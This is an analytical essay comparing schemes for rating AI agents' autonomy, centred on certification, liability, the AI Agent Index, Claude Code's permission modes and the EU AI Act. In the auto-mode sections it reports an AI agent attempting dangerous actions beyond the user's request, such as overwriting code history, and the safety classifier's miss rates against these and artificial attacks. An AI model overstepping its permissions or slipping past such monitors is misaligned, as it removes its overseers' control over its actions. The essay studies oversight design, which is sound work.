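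A bigger difficulty is that Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. Suppose a coordinating agent gives a task to a coding agent and approves its risky steps. The coding agent is at L4 because it has an approver, even though no human has approved anything. The definition is useful to engineers building teams of agents, but a safety rule that relied on L4 would have to require a human approver.

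### The autonomy certificate

Feng and colleagues suggest using the levels in an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. The third-party issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluator METR, or a company.

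The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent for private testing, along with an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The issuer would run its own tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or argument. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

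The certificate caps the agent's autonomy level, so it is aimed at under-declaration. It also deals with some kinds of drift. If the developer adds a tool that can alter a database, or moves the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, the certificate may no longer be valid and the developer has to renew it, though renewal could be quick for a minor change. But a user who starts approving every request without reading it still counts as an approver, so this drift would not trigger a renewal.

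Renewal would also be difficult where users can add tools themselves. An agent with ten optional tools would have 1,024 possible combinations, and the developer might not know which ones were in use. The issuer could instead test the agent with every tool switched on, much as EASA classifies a system by its full capability. Many users would then have an agent certified at a higher level than their own settings warranted.

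### How an issuer might test the level

Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" that assigns an agent's level by the least help it needs to reach a chosen success rate on a set of tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks alone, and if it reaches the threshold, it is L5. If not, a user helps by only approving or rejecting, as at L4, then adds the kind of advice that belongs to L3, and so on until the agent passes.

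An agent's level depends heavily on the choice of threshold. An agent that completes 72% of the tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 93% with advice would be L5 if the threshold were 70%, L4 if it were 80% and L3 if it were 90%. A better model could also raise the agent's level without any change to its controls, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability.

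The test is also a poor match for the certificate. It measures how much help the agent needs, but a cap concerns what the agent does when it should have asked for help. An agent that fails most tasks without advice might still send an email that the user never approved. To enforce a cap, the issuer would need to give the agent many chances to act without permission and count how often it did. Feng and colleagues present the evaluation as an early idea, and an issuer could add a test for unauthorized actions.

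*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, instead proposes scoring an agent's orchestration code, the software that connects the model to its tools, for the impact the agent can have and the oversight it receives. This avoids the cost and risk of running the agent. Feng and colleagues accept this method as a preliminary check but object that code does not capture how the agent and its user interact.

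### A scale for allocating liability

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by Lisa Soder and colleagues, instead uses levels to help courts decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. Its five levels combine three properties: how general the agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside tools and environments. An agent with wide access to the web can therefore rank higher than one confined to a few approved sites, even if their users have the same role.

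Liability would rest mainly with the user at Levels 1 to 3 and shift towards the developer at Levels 4 and 5, though in the brief's summary the shift begins at Level 3. "Developer" covers both the company that builds the model and those that build the software around it. Interface would often hold these companies jointly responsible, so that an injured person would not have to work out which one made the mistake. At Level 5, lawmakers might also consider strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took reasonable care.

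Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, responsibility shifts because an authority has judged the car safe to drive itself, not because of the car's level of autonomy. Interface takes its model from British vehicle law but describes that law as relying on levels. It acknowledges that agents have no comparable authorisation. Without it, the user of a Level 5 agent has much less assurance that it is safe to stop supervising.

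The brief's main argument for levels is that they would reward good controls. If the law held developers of Level 5 agents to a higher standard, they might add approval steps for payments and offer a Level 3 or 4 agent instead. That seems plausible, but a developer could also add dozens of approval requests that hardly anyone reads. The agent would be no safer, and more of the liability would fall on the user.

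Interface warns that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expected the developer to pay for any damage. It concludes that neither party should be "fully off the hook". This is sensible, but it makes the autonomy level less decisive in assigning liability, since a court would still have to examine what each party did.

*Acting with AI* (2026) classifies interactions instead of assigning the agent a level. Its categories are pure tool use, collaborative planning and "autonomous drift". Ordinary product law would govern tool use, and courts would judge collaborative planning by the test they use for control over independent contractors. This approach suits an agent whose role changes from one task to the next. But a court can classify an interaction only after it has happened, so a developer can't use the method to determine before release which duties apply.

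### ExxonMobil's separate scales for capability and permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that ExxonMobil developed for its own use of agents. The framework has one scale for what an agent can do and another for what the company allows it to do.

| Level | Capability (C1 to C5) | Allowed autonomy (A1 to A5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when called | Performs a single bounded task when a person calls it |
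| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Advises, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a defined task | Carries out a series of steps under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work towards a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of individual steps |
| 5 | Runs whole operations and adapts to changes | Makes decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

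An agent's capability level limits its permission level, so a C4 agent can have at most A4 permission. Reviewers start at that maximum and move down one level at a time until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the application must be redesigned.

One of ExxonMobil's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its component agents are C3, but together they can diagnose a fault and start a repair, so reviewers rated the whole system C4. Rating the whole system would also help with the coding agent whose only approver is another agent. The company runs the data system at A3 because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is C3 but may only give advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

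At A3, an action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it, or some other safeguard. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository as reversible because the repository keeps earlier versions, but commands to a chemical plant are not reversible. Reversibility is a useful test, but it works only if someone notices the mistake. Zheng and colleagues call the data repairs reversible but warn that a bad repair could silently lower data quality.

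The organisation that deploys the agent, not the developer, sets the allowed level here. It knows which databases the agent can reach and who is monitoring it, and a developer often doesn't. But ExxonMobil also benefits from letting an agent do more, and the framework has no outside check. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the framework with only these two systems and leave for future work how much level judgements vary between applications.

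### One coding agent on three scales

The schemes can differ widely on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its entry in the AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, describes it as a chatbot in a terminal window that can read files, edit them and run commands. It normally asks permission for edits and commands, but the user can switch on automatic approval. In plan mode, it proposes changes without making them. The user can stop it at any time.

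The Index puts Claude Code at L1 in plan mode and as high as L4 with automatic approval. The other placements below follow from each scheme's definitions. The liability scale placements are approximate, since Interface says that making its levels measurable remains a challenge.

| Setting | Agent level | Liability scale | ExxonMobil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan mode | L1 | 2 or 3, mainly the user | C4, allowed A2 |
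| Asks before each edit and command | L2 | 3, mainly the user | C4, allowed A3 |
| Automatic approval, in a repository that a programmer is watching | L4 | 4, more of it the developer | C4, allowed A3 |
| Automatic approval, with power to delete records from a live database | L4 | 4 or 5, more of it the developer | C4, allowed A4 |

When the programmer turns on automatic approval, the agent level rises from L2 to L4, but ExxonMobil's allowed level stays at A3 because the programmer is supervising and can undo the changes. When the agent gains access to the live database, the agent level stays at L4 because the user's role hasn't changed, but the risk of permanent deletion takes the agent beyond A3. A company that looked only at the agent level would miss this second change, which is the more dangerous one.

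The liability scale gives the oddest result, because a programmer who turns on automatic approval moves some of the liability to Anthropic, even though Anthropic's default was to ask for approval. A court could avoid this by considering who chose the setting, as Interface's warning about careless users suggests it should, but that choice would then matter more than the autonomy level.

Capability is C4 in every row because the software is the same. Switching to a weaker model might lower it to C3, which would rule out A4. The agent level would not change, since the user would have the same controls.

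### Thirty agents, classified from outside

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five agent levels to products on the market. It recorded 45 fields of information for each of 30 agents, or 1,350 entries in all, as of 31 December 2025. The index is a good test of whether people outside a company can assign a level to its product, but a less independent test of the scheme, because Kevin Feng helped write both the index and the paper that proposed the levels. Annotators working without one of the scheme's designers might find the levels harder to apply.

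The team started with 95 candidates and kept those that were public, general-purpose and prominent enough. A product also had to reach at least L2, so the Index can't show how common less autonomous products are.

| Type of product | Number | Usual levels | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 | The assistant tends to act once and then wait for the next message |
| Browser | 5 | L4 to L5 | The agent carries on after the request, with little chance to steer it |
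| Enterprise, during design | 13 | L1 to L2 | A person sets up the triggers, actions and limits |
| Enterprise, once deployed | The same 13 | L3 to L5 | An event such as a new email can start the agent without anyone's involvement |

Individual products do not always fit these ranges. The Index classes Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent as chat products, but both can reach L4. Within one chat product, an ordinary conversation may be L1 and a "deep research" task may be L3 to L5.

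Enterprise products are the hardest to fit into any system of declared levels. A business can build an agent in HubSpot's Breeze by filling in templates, which is L1 to L3 work, but the finished agent can run at L5 whenever a customer record changes. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, although the business can waive it for agents with automatic triggers. HubSpot could accurately describe the design tool as low in autonomy, but that description wouldn't cover the agent that handles the records of the business's customers. The business chooses the final level, often without being able to inspect the underlying model.

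The L5 labels for browser agents are open to question. Feng and colleagues reserve L5 for agents that give the user no control except an off switch. Staufer and colleagues report that Perplexity's Comet browser gives users no means of involvement during a task, which fits that definition. But they add that users "cannot easily intervene" until it finishes, which is a weaker condition. They also found that some browser agents stop for approval before logins and payments, as an L4 agent would. Some product types are also uncertain. Staufer and colleagues discuss an agent called Browser Use alongside Comet as a browser agent, while the AI Agent Index website lists it as an enterprise product.

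### How the annotators chose a level

Seven of the paper's authors annotated the agents. Each handled particular fields across all the agents, which should make the levels more consistent than if each person had handled a few products. The annotators worked from a one-line definition of each level and from public material such as manuals, websites and demonstration videos. Where possible they opened accounts and looked at the interface, but they did not run experiments, so the levels do not come from the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues had proposed. Stein and colleagues suggest inspecting the code, but the annotators could not have done this for most of the products because 23 of the 30 are closed source.

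Platforms on which customers build agents were rated by the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. This rule is cautious, but the resulting rating describes what the platform permits, not what most customers do. Many products were also given a range instead of a single level. Claude Code's range of "L1 to L4" is a fair description, but it rules out only one of the five levels.

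A second annotator reviewed each entry. The reviewers found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries (2.7%), which the team settled by discussion. The team then used GPT-5.2 to look for errors and checked the model's suggestions by hand.

The 2.7% discrepancy rate does not measure agreement about autonomy levels. A reviewer who sees a colleague's answer is more likely to accept it than to reach the same answer alone. Autonomy level is also only one of the 45 fields, so it accounts for 30 entries. All 30 could be among the 37 discrepancies, though that is unlikely.

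To measure agreement, two people would have to classify the agents separately. Researchers often report the result as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance. If two annotators matched on 21 of the 30 agents, and chance alone would produce a match a quarter of the time, kappa would be

(0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.6

Staufer and colleagues report no agreement score, so nobody knows how often another team would choose the same levels. Careful readers could differ on Claude Code's plan mode, for example. The annotators rated it L1 because they compared it to a simple chatbot. But L1 leaves the planning to the user, and in plan mode the agent writes the plan, so L2 or L3 would also be defensible.

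### What missing documents do to the levels

The AI Agent Index found no public information for 227 of its 1,350 entries, about 17%. Among the safety entries, 135 of 240 were empty, about 56%. According to the index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself.

Most of the gaps do not affect the autonomy level directly, but some do. Four products, including HubSpot's and IBM's, had no documented way for the user to stop a running agent. Staufer and colleagues distinguish "none found" from a confirmed absence, because a stop button may exist without appearing in the public manual. An annotator who assumed there was no button might choose too high a level. An undocumented setting that skips approvals could lead to a level that is too low.

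The developers could have filled these gaps. The team sent each company its draft entries and allowed four weeks for corrections. Only 23% replied, and the team received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. The companies had little reason to reply, since no legal duty depended on their answers. If a legal duty did, they would probably reply more often, but they would also have a reason to argue for whichever level suited them.

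Public documents also can't show which settings people use. Claude Code's manual describes automatic approval, but not how many users turn it on or whether they do so more as they gain experience. Anthropic can study this because it can link a user's requests across sessions.

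## Claude Code: how an agent's autonomy changes in use

Claude Code's users decide how closely to supervise it by choosing a permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without asking first. Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* describes six modes, four of which give the user clearly different roles.

| Permission mode | What the agent does without asking | What the user does | Closest agent level |
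|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reads files and explores, but does not edit the code | Edits, rejects or approves a written plan | L1 to L3 |
| Manual | Mostly reads files | Approves most edits, commands and network access | L2 |
| Auto | Anything that a second AI model does not block | Watches, interrupts and answers an occasional prompt | L4 |
| Bypass | Almost anything, with almost no checks | Watches and interrupts | L4, close to L5 |

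A user who approves every action belongs at L2, since an L4 "approver" decides only on consequential steps. Auto mode fits L4 imperfectly, because the second model, the classifier, makes most of those decisions. Users can write rules that require their approval for particular commands, but someone who writes none may go all day without approving anything. That user can still interrupt and redirect the agent at any time, whereas an L5 user can only shut it off.

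A programmer could use all four modes in a day with the same model and product. In the morning she asks for a plan, changes part of it and approves it with the option that also starts auto mode, so a single keystroke takes her to L4. Before the agent touches a live customer database, she switches to manual mode. In the evening she leaves the agent running in bypass mode on an isolated machine.

Staufer and colleagues warn that when one chat product spans several autonomy levels, users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences. Claude Code reduces this risk by displaying the current mode, which shows what the agent is allowed to do but not whether anyone is watching the agent.

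### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026, examined how much independence people give agents. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. They also sampled 998,481 separate actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, but could not link those actions into sessions. For privacy reasons they could not read the conversations, so Claude judged matters such as how complex a task was and whether a person was involved.

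Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them with full auto-approval, so nobody approved individual actions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

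The longest turns also grew. Between about October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed around 45 seconds.

Some of the rise in auto-approval between new and experienced users may reflect who kept using the agent. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged almost five a day. People who disliked or distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching that many. The Volvo trial, by contrast, followed the same drivers for a month. Some of the rise may also reflect users discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start, since manual approval was the default at the time.

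### A setting, an action and a length of time

The three figures measure different things. Auto-approval is a setting the user chooses, an interruption is an action the user takes, and turn length is elapsed time. Any of them can change without the others.

Turn length is the least direct measure of autonomy because it also depends on the model's speed. Anthropic mentions a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If output speed were the only limit, a 45-minute turn would take 18 minutes in that mode, though the agent would do the same work with the same independence.

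Interruptions are hard to compare with approvals. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, and so has little need to interrupt it. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched their oversight from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but they step in far less often than manual users approve actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns and that each user prompt sets off around ten actions. If half of those actions needed approval (an invented figure), a manual user would answer 20 approval requests per session. A user who interrupts 9% of turns does so about once every three sessions.

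Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue by themselves.

The study of 400,000 sessions measured autonomy by who made the decisions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. On this measure, a user in auto mode may still be a collaborator in planning. A prompt from a novice at the task typically led to about five actions, and one from an expert to about 12, so two people could choose the same mode and get quite different amounts of independent work from it.

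### Why better models do not fully explain longer turns

The length of the longest turns rose fairly steadily. If better models were the only cause, it should have jumped whenever Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself was improving.

The steady rise is weaker evidence than the decline that followed. People may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden gain in capability could lead to a gradual gain in trust. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, although there is no reason to think the models had become less capable. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people were returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Either change could shorten turns even if the model stayed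 the same.

Anthropic also argues that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. But METR's figure measures how long a person would work and the other measures how long the agent ran, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, the gap does not measure unused autonomy.

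The Claude Code data broadly support Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a choice separate from capability, but users make much of that choice after release.

### The change of default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview. At the time, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described manual approval as "a safe default". On 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began starting in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's release notes (2026) list the same change for every plan and provider on 28 September.

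People who had already chosen another default generally kept it. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in manual mode. Two new users could therefore install the same version on the same day, and one could start at L2 and the other at L4.

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that manual approval had become a habit. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. The 97% figure does not prove carelessness, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. People also reject plans for reasons of taste, which rarely arise with a single command.

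Many people avoided the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. As of June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run unasked, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. Manual mode was still the default, so many people had drifted away from it before Anthropic changed the setting.

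Auto mode replaces permission prompts with checks by a classifier. The agent can read files and edit most of those in the project folder freely, and the classifier reviews most other actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages of review. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about any action the first flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't influence the result. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. Permission prompts resume after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

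### Auto mode against manual review

Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through the task, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

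| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. A system that required both to approve would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone, for a total of 89.6%. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline similar to that of drivers who stop watching the road.

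The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A programmer has more reason to read a command that would delete her own database. The experiment is good evidence that approval prompts can fail badly, but they probably fail less often for people with something at stake.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged these sessions, and they came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

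These are percentages only of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. Suppose the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions (both figures are invented). Serious harm would occur in about 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. The people who chose auto mode may also have been doing different work.

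The classifier did worse in an earlier Anthropic test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous that went beyond the user's request. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up some code does not give permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

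The company later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation. Its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Auto mode probably does better than a typical reviewer but may still do worse than a careful one.

Anthropic designed or commissioned all of these tests, and it has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but an outside replication with people working on their own code would be useful.

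### Whether a new default is a new level

Whether the August change raised Claude Code's level depends on what the level describes. If it describes the greatest autonomy a user can switch on, the level did not change, because bypass mode already existed. The AI Agent Index's range of L1 to L4 would have stayed the same, and an autonomy certificate that capped the agent at L4 would have remained valid on that point, although its issuer might have wanted to test the new classifier.

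If the level describes what the developer expects of an ordinary user, it rose from L2 to L4. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by the designer's intention, and a default is good evidence of intention because it applies to everyone who does not choose something else. A new default can also change behaviour much faster than experience does. In the February study, new users fully auto-approved about 20% of their sessions, and the share rose only to a little over 40% after hundreds of sessions. If all new users ran the same number of sessions and four out of five kept the new default (an invented figure), at least 80% of their sessions would begin without step-by-step approval.

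A developer could reasonably object that users haven't lost control. They can return to manual mode with a keystroke, and those who would otherwise have chosen bypass mode now have a check they lacked. A move from L2 to L4 reflects the fact that people approve fewer steps, but not that a classifier now reviews those steps.

That is a good argument against treating the level as a measure of risk, but a weaker one against changing the level, because agent levels describe the user's role and the default role has changed. If the declared level is supposed to tell people what the developer expects them to do, this change of default should count as a change of level. A developer that declared L2 in July and kept that label in September would have been under-declaring.

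An outside inspector would have a reasonable chance of noticing the change in the default, because the code-inspection method that Cihon, Stein and colleagues propose would normally cover the default settings. It would not detect the earlier drift, when the default was still manual and users were approving nearly everything.

### Weaker oversight or better oversight

Oversight arguably weakens as people stop approving steps. Experienced users give up many decisions and interrupt only slightly more often. The agent may also ask them fewer questions. In February, Anthropic called the agent's own pauses "an important kind of oversight" and found that on complex tasks Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Auto mode now encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for such questions, according to Anthropic's documentation. People also seem less involved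 in harder work. In the February sample of other companies' agents, Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

The other reading is that people now supervise where their judgement is useful. They reject many plans, make most of the planning decisions, and step in more often as they gain experience. The approvals they have given up were worth little if the 13.6% result is close to typical. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action.

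Both readings could be partly right. The classifier may prevent more harm than the prompts did, even if users pay less attention. The product would then be safer but have weaker human oversight, much as with the delegated oversight that EASA has proposed for aircraft.

The interruption rate can't show which reading is right. Suppose that ten turns in every thousand contain a dangerous action and that users interrupt 90 of the thousand. Users who interrupt at random will catch about one of the ten, while users who recognise danger could catch all ten, but the interruption rate is 9% in both cases. The useful measure is the share of dangerous actions that users stop before the damage is done. If experienced users with auto-approval stop a larger share in time than they did when approving each step, the second reading is right about human oversight. If they interrupt dangerous turns no more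 often than safe ones, the first reading is right.

Anthropic could use the staggered change of default to measure its effect on harm. From 14 August to 28 September, new Team sessions started in auto mode by default, while Enterprise sessions generally still started in manual mode. Anthropic could grade a random sample of all sessions from both groups, before and after 14 August, rather than only those its safety system flagged. If serious unintended harm fell among Team users relative to Enterprise users, that would support the new default. Enterprise customers differ from Team customers in many ways, but comparing the change in each group removes the effect of differences that stay constant. Randomly assigning new users to a default would be a better test.

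Companies that use Claude Code can collect some of the evidence themselves. On 15 October, Anthropic added data fields that let them tell the classifier's decisions from those made by their own permission rules. On 21 October, it added a record of each action that a rule, the classifier or another safeguard had stopped or questioned. That record would have helped, but Claude Code stopped sending it six days later, and Anthropic gave no reason in the release notes.

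## Can a general-purpose agent be given a legal level?

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but does not list those levels. Most agents meet the definition, but the heaviest legal duties that apply to them depend on the use the supplier intends, not on how autonomous they are.

Suppose the owner of an online shop in the EU gives one agent three jobs. It drafts email replies to customers, which she edits or approves before they go out. It changes the code of the live website and requests her approval only for changes it rates as risky. It reorders stock within a budget of €2,000 while she is on a flight, and she reads the receipts when she lands. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, she is a collaborator for the emails (L2), an approver for the code (L4) and an observer for the purchases (L5).

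### How the AI Act treats the three jobs

The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check before sale, such as a medical device. A system is also high-risk if its supplier, or provider, intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The provider itself assesses whether the system is high-risk before release, under the supervision of national authorities. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. The customer, or deployer, must monitor the system in use.

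None of the shopkeeper's three jobs is likely to be high-risk. The law professor Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg examine similar cases in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (2026). They conclude that a coding agent that installs security updates on personal computers fits neither category, and that an agent that books flights or restaurant tables is normally subject only to transparency duties. A bad code change could take the shop offline, and a bad purchase could waste the whole budget with nobody watching, but neither possibility makes the agent high-risk.

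If the shopkeeper asks the same agent to rank job applicants, the use is on the list, even if she makes every final decision herself. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification". A provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people, which ranking applicants probably involves.

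An autonomy scale would reverse the order, with the unattended purchases at the top and the closely supervised ranking near the bottom. The Act's order makes sense for its purpose, since an unfair ranking can harm an applicant whether or not a person approves it. But the Act does little to address the risk that nobody is there to stop a mistake.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

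Transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. A provider must design a chatbot to tell people they are dealing with AI. Hacker and Holweg argue that an email written by an agent needs no such notice, because the recipient does not interact with the system directly. The provider must still mark generated text in a form that machines can detect.

### When an agent has no single purpose

The Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". This resembles design intent, but the Act, unlike J3016, lists the evidence that counts: instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents.

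Assessing risk by intended purpose works for a system that sorts job applications, but a general-purpose agent has no comparable purpose to assess. A policy brief from CERNAI (2026) argues that any purpose specific enough for a meaningful risk assessment "would mischaracterise the system".

Hacker and Holweg argue that a general-purpose agent is not high-risk unless its provider intended it for a listed use. They point to Article 25, under which a customer who redirects a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes its provider. That rule would be pointless if every general-purpose system were high-risk from the start.

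The European Commission took a stricter view in May 2026, a month after the paper. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help a provider that advertises the system for that use.

Hacker and Holweg's argument does not refute this reading, because Article 25 would still cover systems whose providers had properly excluded high-risk uses. A better objection is that the Commission stretches the word "intended". It relies partly on whether a use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable, but a provider can foresee a use without intending it.

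The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. The newsletter article *Draft high-risk guidelines* (EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

Suppose the provider of the shop's agent advertises it for "any office task" and says nothing about hiring. Under the Commission's draft, the whole agent would probably be high-risk, even for customers who only use it to draft emails. Hacker and Holweg would not count it as high-risk until somebody used it for hiring.

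If the provider clearly excludes hiring in all its materials, the agent is outside the high-risk rules on both readings. If the shopkeeper then uses it to rank applicants, she becomes the provider and would have to answer for training data she has never seen. Hacker and Holweg call compliance "almost impossible" for people in her position.

Lawmakers tried to help such customers in 2026. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that the original provider must now give the new provider technical documentation, a list of known limitations, and access for testing. But the original provider escapes this duty if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A provider that words this exclusion carefully avoids the high-risk rules and doesn't have to help a customer who breaks the exclusion. This gives companies a reason to declare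 a narrow purpose for a very capable agent, much as a carmaker may gain from declaring SAE Level 2.

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a summary of a paper he wrote with eight colleagues, Adam Leon Smith concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in use cannot meet the Act's essential requirements today. If he is right, the Commission's reading would push providers to exclude high-risk uses, and many would have good reason to.

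Autonomy matters directly in one part of the Act, the rules for the models that agents run on. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. The company that makes the model must then assess and reduce that risk, but its duties are the same whether the shopkeeper approves every email or none. Enforcement of the Act is still new, and Euronews reported on its first test only in October 2026, in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*.

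### Singapore's framework and the European code

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework lists autonomy as one of several factors in an agent's risk, along with its access to sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse its actions, and has no numbered autonomy levels. It recommends that organisations restrict the agent's tools and permissions, and choose checkpoints where a person must approve an action. The framework is voluntary, but organisations that use agents remain responsible under existing law.

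The shopkeeper could follow most of this advice, for example by limiting the agent to known suppliers and requiring approval before it deletes customer records. The advice is less useful for deciding what she must do, since the framework leaves that judgement to her.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it gives model makers a way to meet their binding duties. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a company that follows the code has to test its model as it would work inside an agent, with tools and in longer tasks. The code uses risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, not on the role a particular user plays.

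| Scheme | Numbered autonomy levels? | What the duties depend on | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Mainly intended purpose for systems, and capabilities for models | Yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | No | Risk, permissions and the ability to reverse an action | No |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but it has capability-based risk tiers | Systemic risk from the model | No, though the underlying duties are |

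### An old objection from the Pentagon's advisers

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, criticised autonomy levels in its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. It argued that they focus designers' attention on the computer instead of on how computer and operator work together. Levels also suggest that a vehicle operates at one level for a whole mission, but a person may control some functions while the computer handles others. The board recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels and instead decide, for each mission, how people and machines should share the work.

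A surveillance drone might hold its altitude on its own while an operator points the camera and a commander approves the route. No single level describes this arrangement. The shopkeeper's agent has the same problem, since its three jobs are at L2, L4 and L5, and their average of about 3.7 doesn't describe any of them.

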